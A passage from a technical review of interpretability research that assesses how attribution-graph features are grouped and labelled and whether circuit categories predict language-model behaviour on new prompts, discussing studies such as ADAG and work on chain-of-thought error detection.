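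Two graphs can contain groups with the same label and still perform different computations. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, use the label "say X" for output features that promote a specific token X, such as "say DAG" in their acronym graph. Lindsey and colleagues found "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say rabbit" in a graph of Haiku finishing a rhyming couplet. These groups share a label across acronyms, factual recall and verse, but finding one is little evidence about how the model arrived at X, because any model that outputs words needs something near its last layers to raise the probability of the right one.

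The definition of a "say X" feature also varies. A "say a capital" feature promotes a whole class of words, not one token. Birardi and Paulo apply the "say X" label to features in layer 7 or later that fire mainly on function words such as "is" and "the", and take X from a nearby content word. Their rule does not depend on which tokens the feature promotes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a language model assigns the label after reading sample passages and a list of promoted tokens. A feature could meet one of these definitions and fail another, so two papers that both report "say X" features may have found different things.

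### Grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG*, released in April 2026, replaces manual grouping with a calculation. It computes an attribution profile for each neuron in a circuit. The profile lists each prompt token's contribution to the neuron's activation and the neuron's contribution to each of the most likely next tokens (five in these experiments). Labels based only on nearby text would miss much of this information, because in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

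Two neurons count as similar if the same words activate them and they have similar effects on the output. For neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $a$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists and $b$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity is the harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$, averaged over the set of prompts $C_{ij}$ on which both neurons appear:

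$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,a_{ij}^{(c)}\,b_{ij}^{(c)}}{a_{ij}^{(c)}+b_{ij}^{(c)}}$$

The harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$ is high only when both are high. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and another suppresses it, their similarity can be zero even if the same words activate both.

The formula also assigns a similarity of zero to any two neurons that never appear on the same prompt. A neuron that appears only on questions about Texas and one that appears only on questions about California therefore score zero, however similar their roles are. They can be in the same group only through other neurons that resemble both.

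Spectral clustering then treats the neurons as a network with links of strength $S$ and looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. A person sets the number of groups, which was 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of medical prompts. No single number is clearly best supported by the data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as groups become more distinct, was only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A variant of the method reached 0.27, but its groups had very unequal sizes and more often combined neurons with opposite effects. *ADAG* favours groups of similar size so that no single group dominates the analysis. Similar sizes make a diagram easier to read, but a model's real functions need not involve similar numbers of neurons.

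Some of the groups clearly affect the model's output. One, labelled "capital city first token", appears both on the Dallas prompt and on a prompt whose answer is "Sacramento". Switching it off changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas" on the first prompt and from "Sacramento" to "California" on the second. This is good evidence that the two prompts share a step, and nobody had to decide in advance which neurons belonged to it.

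The step from city to state is less clear. The people who drew the Dallas graph by hand kept Dallas and Texas apart, but *ADAG* produced a single group labelled "Dallas Texas". It used 64 groups for questions about many states, which may have been too few to separate each city from its state. Switching off this group cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Switching off the similarly named "Los Angeles California" group had a much smaller effect, leaving "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a little lower than most other removals did.

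*ADAG* makes the grouping repeatable, and no one has to judge what the neurons mean to group them. People still choose the prompts, the pruning threshold, the number of outputs and the number of groups.

### Scoring the descriptions

The same study compared an expert's and language models' descriptions of eight groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues had selected by hand for the Dallas question. Each description covered what activates a group and how the group affects the output. A language model then tried to use each description to predict the actual contributions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

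| Group | Inputs, expert | Inputs, machine | Outputs, expert | Outputs, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Say a capital | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight groups | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On average, the machine descriptions were as good as the expert's for inputs and better for outputs. But the comparison favours the machine, because the researchers generated 20 machine descriptions of each group and kept the one that scored best on this same measure. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, and it may predict best from its own phrasing. The scores also don't measure whether the groups were right, since people had already chosen the groups.

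The short names that a language model gives the groups are less dependable. *ADAG* prints two lists of names for the numbered groups in the capitals data. If the numbers refer to the same groups in both lists, group 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. Group 8 suppresses "factual city answers" in one and "Phoenix Arizona" in the other. An analyst who compared graphs by these names could conclude that identical groups differ.

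The medical analysis has a similar problem. It labels one group "urgent medication reminders" in a table and "medical pronouns" in the text, but an experiment led the researchers to suspect that the group helps the model follow instructions in general.

### Testing features on new prompts

Birardi and Paulo label features by observing them on additional text. A language model extracts the main concepts from a prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". In the first version of the method, from November 2025, people still vetted the list of concepts. A program records where each feature fires on each probe, and fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles: detecting a single word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relation, or being a "say X" feature. Features with the same role and name form a group.

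Anyone can inspect these rules, but they reflect the judgment of the people who wrote them. The four roles extend those in earlier hand-made case studies, and the researchers tuned the thresholds on pilot circuits. The program also relies on a list of 87 English function words, and it gave incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French ones.

Several clustering algorithms, applied to about 8,000 features without the rules, selected between 8 and 13 groups, so the data do not favour having exactly four roles. When one of the algorithms was forced to produce four groups, they agreed moderately with the rules, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The boundaries between the four roles are fairly stable, since moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed at most 1.5% of the assignments.

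Birardi and Paulo tested the labels with the same kind of swap as Lindsey and colleagues, suppressing one state's groups and amplifying another's. In one experiment, the target was always Dallas, which has a human annotation, and the original prompt was about a city in one of the other 49 states.

| Dallas features amplified | States from which the answer became "Austin", out of 49 | Average number of features amplified |
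|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| The 100 most influential features, unlabelled | 6 | 100 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

The labels carry information, since shuffling them eliminated every success. However, a state counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked at any of several strengths. Only 30% of the individual combinations worked for the automatic groups and 26% for the human ones. The automatic and human groups also did about equally well despite their very different sizes. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a grouping is the only correct one.

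Labels can also leak into a control. In an earlier version of the unlabelled test, the program could still use the automatic labels to choose subsets of the 100 most influential features. The program succeeded from 69% of the states in that version, compared with 12% after the correction. It also tried fewer combinations in the corrected test, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

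Across all 2,450 swaps between states, the labelled groups produced the intended answer 31.4% of the time at the default settings, compared with 4.6% for random features matched in number and layer. Choosing the best settings for each swap raised the labelled groups' success rate to 72.8%. The rate for random features was 0.7%, which is puzzling because trying more settings should not lower the success rate, but the labelled groups did much better in both cases.

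However, random features removed the original answer in 83.4% of swaps, nearly as often as the labelled groups did (92.8%). Making an answer disappear by suppressing a group is therefore weak evidence for the group's label, while steering the model to a particular new answer is much stronger evidence.

### Language models as annotators

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reads five passages on which a feature fires, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a description. It then sorts the descriptions into named groups and revises them. It doesn't receive the features' layers or the edges between features.

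Two tests compared the automated groups of features with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In the feature test, a language model reads a description of a group and must pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In the text test, the model must pick the five passages out of ten that activate the group's members.

| Groups | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Machine, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
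| Machine, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favours the machine because it uses the same kind of written descriptions that the machine used to form its groups. People who trace circuits also look at the prompt and the surrounding graph. The text test is fairer, and people and the machine did about equally well on it. Neither test measures whether people and the machine group the same features together, and the paper gives no figure for this.

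An experiment on about 200 addition problems shows that a group can be coherent and easy to describe without revealing how the model computes its answer. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Of the 1,885 groups that the annotator formed in the addition graphs of Gemma 2 2B, only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test.

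### Whether machine labels remove human categories

The annotator did much better on 100 two-step questions about capitals, finding a group for the unnamed state or country in 97 of them. Amplifying these groups made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt and the model's three most likely answers. A language model that knows geography can guess that Texas should be the middle step of the Dallas question without seeing any features. GPT-5 mini was instructed to take group names only from the feature descriptions, which may have limited such guessing.

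Those instructions contain many human categories. They tell the annotator to keep "say X" separate from X, discard nearly all groups about grammar, and use everyday words. These instructions are one possible reason the annotator named so few arithmetic mechanisms. Another possible reason is that its training text contains many sentences about Texas but few names for the steps a neural network uses to add. Repeating the experiment with instructions that allow technical names would help distinguish between the two explanations.

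The unit of analysis also affects which categories appear. The same procedure grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons. For the same model and the same question about the state containing Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. A catalogue of motifs based on neurons would therefore omit this prompt's two-step pattern.

Searches for new motifs can also rely on old categories. The researchers annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had a second language model score each one for interest. Three of the model's five scales describe patterns from published graphs, with Dallas as an example, and the other two cover anything surprising or notable.

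One graph the search picked out came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which Gemma completes with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, and the researchers suggest that the model was planning to name a river. Lindsey and colleagues also describe planning in Haiku, where features for "rabbit" become active before the model writes the second line of a couplet. Changing those features changed the line's last word. In the highway sentence, the river features might only make "Fork" more likely, because "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. Calling both cases planning makes them look more alike than the evidence shows.

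Using a language model to assign roles removes the quirks of one analyst and makes the procedure easier to repeat, but human categories can still enter through the instructions, the choice of units and the model's training text.

### Agreement between people, and controls

A direct way to measure how much a grouping depends on the analyst is to have several people group the same features independently, ideally without seeing the prompt or the answer. The comparisons above cannot measure this because *ADAG* used one expert, and the other two studies compared their methods with a single published annotation of each graph. Low agreement would be a serious problem for any claim that two graphs contain the same motif because their groups have the same names. Even if people mostly agreed, the groups could still be wrong, since people share many categories.

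Random networks can serve as a further control. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that automatic scores for feature descriptions can be similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. That result concerns individual features. An equivalent control for motifs would be to build, group and label graphs from a random network, then count how often the annotator reports a two-step pattern.

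Another useful control would keep the Dallas prompt but substitute features from an unrelated graph. If the annotator still reported a Texas group, that label would be coming from the prompt. The 97 out of 100 result would be more convincing with this baseline.

### What labels imply for the two pairs of prompts

Birardi and Paulo compared the features in the Dallas and Oakland graphs of Gemma 2 2B directly. The graphs share 148 features, while 55 appear only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph, a Jaccard index of 0.56. Of the shared features, 119 have the same group name in both graphs and 29 have different names. Fifteen of those 29 are "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other, because the method takes names from probe prompts about different cities. Comparing the names would count these shared features as mismatches. This pair of graphs is unusually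 similar, at about the 93rd percentile of pairs of states.

The nearest evidence for the bomb prompt is *ADAG*'s medical analysis of Llama, in which switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. Redirecting a dangerous request and naming a capital are different jobs under any ordinary description. But an analyst could label the last group in the Dallas graph "say Austin" and the last group in the bomb graph "say I", and count both as "say X".

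Under the functional-role criterion, Dallas and Oakland match and Dallas and the bomb request don't, as expected, when the middle step has a label such as "the state containing the city". As with descriptions of an algorithm, a narrower or broader label can change one of these verdicts. Swaps with shuffled labels can show that labels at a chosen level of detail help to control the model's answers, but not that the level was chosen independently. Here, the analyst already knew which pair was supposed to match.

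## Evidence from prediction: whether circuit categories hold on new prompts

An analyst who already knows which prompts should match can adjust a label, threshold or mapping until they do. This is harder to do, even by accident, when the analyst must predict something about prompts that nobody has studied. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender or use gender directly. Both readings hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and researchers can only distinguish them by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

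Researchers have rarely set out to measure how well findings about some members of a circuit category carry over to others, a property called projectibility. But several studies have done nearly the same thing by sorting cases by one property of their circuits and then checking another.

### Recognising mistakes from the shape of a graph

Language models often solve a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution graphs can reveal which steps are wrong. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For each step, they drew an attribution graph at the step's last token and pruned it to the parts that most influenced the output.

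They then turned each graph into a list of numbers of three kinds:

- **Global statistics** include the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token.
- **Node statistics** describe how strongly the features fire, how much influence they have, and how many there are in each layer.
- **Wiring statistics** include the density of edges, the presence of hubs, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

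A classifier built from many small decision trees learned to tell wrong steps from correct ones using only the numbers in the list, which don't record which features are active or what they respond to.

The main score, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50%. The table compares classifiers trained on different tasks with the best simpler method, which in each case used only the model's output probabilities.

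| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9 | 45.8 and 61.6 | 65.2 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 55.1 and 69.6 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| Word problems | 70.2 | 44.4 and 57.0 | 70.6 | 62.6 |

The graphs were clearly informative within a task. Across tasks, the classifiers' average score fell from 79.5 to 55.6, and only one of the six beat the simpler method. Two scored below 50, so they tended to rate correct steps as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones.

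The study also reports average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Subtracting the base rate of errors gives the average gain from knowing that the classifier flagged a step. In arithmetic, 1.2% of steps were wrong and the classifier trained on arithmetic had an average precision of 28.9%, a gain of about 28 points. The classifiers trained on Boolean expressions and word problems had gains of 1.4 and 0.3 points on the same steps. On word problems, the gain was about 8 points for the classifier trained on them, about 1 point for the arithmetic classifier, and slightly below zero for the Boolean one.

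Training the classifier on errors from all three tasks restored most of the performance, but that doesn't show that "wrong step" is a general structural category. The classifier may have learned three separate patterns under one label. Training on two tasks and testing on the third would be a better test of generality.

Anyone who proposes a general structural category, such as "sound reasoning has a dense graph", should therefore expect to recheck it for each task. Wiring also contributed least to the classifier's success. In arithmetic, removing the wiring statistics lowered AUROC by 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the global statistics and 4.2 for the node statistics. The three kinds of statistics overlap, so each might do better alone than these figures suggest. The result also concerns whole graphs, and a small pattern with labelled nodes might generalise better.

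Some of the success came from looking at steps the model had already written. When Zhao and colleagues drew the graph just before each step began, AUROC fell to 86.0 on arithmetic and 68.7 on Boolean expressions but stayed at about 70 on word problems.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, found more agreement across datasets. They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave, using retrieved documents, to questions from each of three datasets. In all three, the graphs for wrong answers had more triads with no edges and fewer "branch" triads, in which two nodes point to a third. A detector that used such statistics was 11.5% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its own answer was right.

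However, Guo and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same dataset. All three datasets also require the model to combine facts from several passages, so they have more in common than Boolean expressions and word problems do. The paper also describes the branch triad inconsistently, first defining it as two nodes pointing to one and later interpreting it as one node sending information to several, which is a different motif.

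A smaller study, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), had less success in sorting mistakes into types. It examined 57 failures in following instructions, writing code and solving maths problems, 23 of them with detailed attribution graphs. The failures did not form clean clusters on any single structural measure, though combinations of measures might separate them.

### Stable circuits and reliable answers

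A model that uses the same circuit for every version of a task may perform better on new versions. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tested this idea on addition in Gemma 2 2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun ranked the model's edges by how much removing each one changed performance, then compared the rankings. This method combines the shared-parts and intervention criteria.

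Counting subtasks as equivalent when their rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher produced about five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second. They should have been in the same family if the model treated *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike. Consistent with this split, swapping the operands changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 points for some pairs of subtasks. The size of the numbers can't explain the change, because both orders use the same numbers.

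The number of families is less reliable. At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one family, and 80% of the families emerged between 0.58 and 0.79, so a small shift in the threshold near 0.6 can change the count considerably.

Sun's experiments on Boolean expressions show how much the prediction can depend on the analyst. Sun tested whether adding parentheses changed phi-1.5's circuits and accuracy.

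| Operators in the expression | Circuits | Accuracy after adding parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | Different | Fell by 40% |
| "not", "and" | Different | Roughly stable |
| "not", "and", "or" | Different | Roughly stable |

Sun had expected this, because parentheses make no difference to an expression that contains only "not" but can change the meaning of the others. The circuits alone would have led to the same prediction in all three cases, so predicting the loss of accuracy also required Sun's knowledge of which expressions the model should treat alike.

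In a third experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking for a chain of thought raised their accuracy and made their circuits more similar across five random parts of the dataset. Sun notes that random parts are not really different subtasks, so the experiment measures how much the circuits vary by chance.

Sun reports accuracy gaps in particular comparisons but does not report how well stability predicts accuracy on held-out subtasks. Unstable circuits may also be harmless, like the interchangeable copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Sun accepts that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, but argues that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalise better.

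### Checking whether a known mechanism is still at work

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts with algorithms that earlier researchers had tested by intervention. It uses them to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct will answer correctly after a change to the prompt, such as a translation, a typo or a new wording.

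Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly as follows for indirect object identification, the task of completing "Paul handed the keys to". The algorithm has a variable for whether the right name came first or second in the prompt. The researchers copy the activity that represents this variable from a new prompt into several prompts the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, they conclude the model has computed the variable properly on the new prompt and will probably answer that prompt correctly.

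The method was the best predictor for eight of the ten changes tested across five tasks. On average, its AUROC was 13.8% higher than that of earlier methods. When the names came from another language, it scored 99.7, compared with 76.7 for the model's own confidence.

In a more controlled comparison from the same study, Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of simple classifier on activity that represents an algorithm's variables and on the remaining, "background" activity. Across the ten changes, the average AUROC was 78 for the variables and 68 for the background. The variables did better on seven changes and worse on three, including reworded name prompts, where they scored 66.5 and the background 74.9. Activity with a known causal role is therefore usually a better guide to new prompts than background activity.

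*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied small models trained on strings of parentheses that fit two rules equally well: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or correct nesting. Models with a certain kind of attention head usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Yet in one version of the experiment, ablating these heads left the behaviour unchanged, so an analyst who relied only on interventions would have dismissed heads that helped predict it.

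A common cause could explain this result. Whatever led a model to develop the heads during training may also have led it to learn the nesting rule, even if the finished model no longer needs the heads to apply it. This would fit Boyd's account of kinds.

### Common features and variable graphs

A linear probe is a simple classifier used to detect a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activity at one layer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) drew attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the model's next word. They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using 100 prompts per concept at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, for a total of about 10,400 graphs.

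For every graph, they calculated 35 statistics of the same three kinds that Zhao and colleagues used. They averaged each statistic over the 100 prompts and used the averages to predict the accuracy of each concept's probe at each layer. On concept-layer combinations left out of training, predicted and true accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the predictions explained 84% of the variance. A baseline that used only the layer had a correlation of 0.08.

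That baseline is weaker than it should be, because some concepts are easier to read than others at every layer. After the researchers subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the baseline's correlation rose to 0.59, compared with 0.93 for the graph statistics. From the middle layers onwards, the training data also usually included a near-copy of each left-out graph, because graphs for neighbouring layers had a Jaccard index of about 0.9.

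Leaving out a whole concept is a stricter test. In Gemma, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. In Llama 3.2 1B, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 depending on the concept. Whether the structural pattern generalises to new concepts may therefore depend on the model.

Palit and colleagues also used the particular features in a prompt's graph to predict how confidently the probe would classify that prompt. This worked well for toxicity, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, and moderately well for truthfulness, at up to 0.66. The features explained at most 23% of the variance for sentiment and 14% for reasoning.

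Most features in a graph varied from prompt to prompt, but the most predictive ones appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that different circuits for a concept share a stable core. However, some of the difference in frequency is bound to result from how they chose the features. They picked the predictive features from a pool of 100 highly active ones, using the same prompts on which they then counted them, and a feature that appears on only one or two prompts can rarely predict much. It would be more convincing to count the chosen features on new prompts and compare them with others from the same pool.

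A common feature may also have little to do with the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared on 87 of the 100 prompts but fired about equally on positive and negative ones, apparently because it responds to the language of film reviews. It resembles the template features that Li and Subramani found. Features in early layers may be especially prone to this. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared the features for pairs of entities from the same domain, using five wordings for each entity. Overlap exceeded chance in all four domains and was 1.4 to 3.0 times as high in early layers as in late ones.

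Even on a single prompt, the relevant subgraph depends on which output the analyst wants to explain. Removing features found only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word. Removing features found only in the next-word graph changed the word every time but barely affected the toxicity score. Anyone claiming that a motif recurs should therefore state which output the graphs explain.

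### The same output from different computations

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of causing this, mainly in Pythia-1.4B. They first had the model continue the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences, always choosing its most likely next token, and about 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. They then made a second set of prompts by showing the model each looping phrase twice, and it kept repeating the phrase. Each pair of prompts produced the same repeated text.

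Mahaut and Franzon tried top-p sampling, which picks at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a limit *p*. When the prompt already contained several repetitions, the copying prompts tended to produce the same phrase again even at high values of *p*, while the natural prompts more often led to different text. Results from one group would therefore have been a poor guide to the other, although an analyst who grouped these cases by output would expect the same remedy to work on both.

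The computations also differed between natural and copying prompts. The model's confidence was high from the first repetition on natural prompts, but on copying prompts it started low and became high only after about two cycles. Two attention heads supported repetition on both types of prompt, a third did so only on natural prompts, and a fourth almost only on copying prompts.

These findings are not entirely independent, because top-p sampling works on the model's next-token probabilities. A difference in confidence would by itself produce a different response to sampling. The evidence about heads comes from estimates of which tokens each head promotes, not from removing the heads. The smallest model relied on the same two heads for both kinds of prompt.

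The two mechanisms may also combine. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that after a natural loop has produced a few repetitions, those repetitions trigger the copying mechanism as well. If so, two cases could belong to different categories in the first cycle but the same category by the tenth.

The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues also shared only some of their parts, but they worked on each other's prompts. An analyst could not tell by counting shared heads whether another case is like this one or like theirs.

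### What the studies held out

The scores in these studies are not directly comparable because the predictions differ in difficulty and the researchers used different measures. It is more useful to compare which cases they excluded from the analysis and what they compared their predictions with.

| Study | Basis for prediction | What it predicts | Held out | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Graph statistics | Wrong reasoning steps | Steps, then whole tasks | Output probabilities and activations |
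| Guo and colleagues | Graph statistics | Wrong answers | Questions from the same dataset | The model's own judgement |
| Sun | Ranking of edges | Gaps in accuracy | Nothing | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Variables in a known algorithm | Correct answers | Prompts with a new format, language or wording | Confidence and other activations |
| Palit and colleagues | Graph statistics | Accuracy of a probe | Layers, then whole concepts | Average for the layer |
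| Mahaut and Franzon | Repeated output | Response to sampling | Nothing | None |

Only two of the studies held out a whole task or concept, and in both the structural statistics sometimes failed badly. Counterfactual simulation usually did better, but its tests were easier because the prompts changed while the task stayed the same. It also required researchers to know the algorithm in advance.

None of the studies used the Dallas, Oakland or bomb graphs. Moving from Dallas to Oakland is like the easier tests, in which the task stays the same. Moving from Dallas to the bomb request changes the task, and the results of Zhao and colleagues give little reason to expect similar wiring to support predictions from one task to another.

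No published study appears to have scored all four criteria on the same subgraphs. Huang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, since they applied one kind of classifier to causal and background activity on the same inputs, but they did not test wiring or overlap. Zhao and colleagues compared wiring with other statistics, but used none that identify a feature or describe its role. Palit and colleagues used graph statistics to predict a probe's accuracy at a layer, but individual features to predict its confidence on a prompt. Any ranking of the four criteria therefore has to combine results from different models, tasks and measures.
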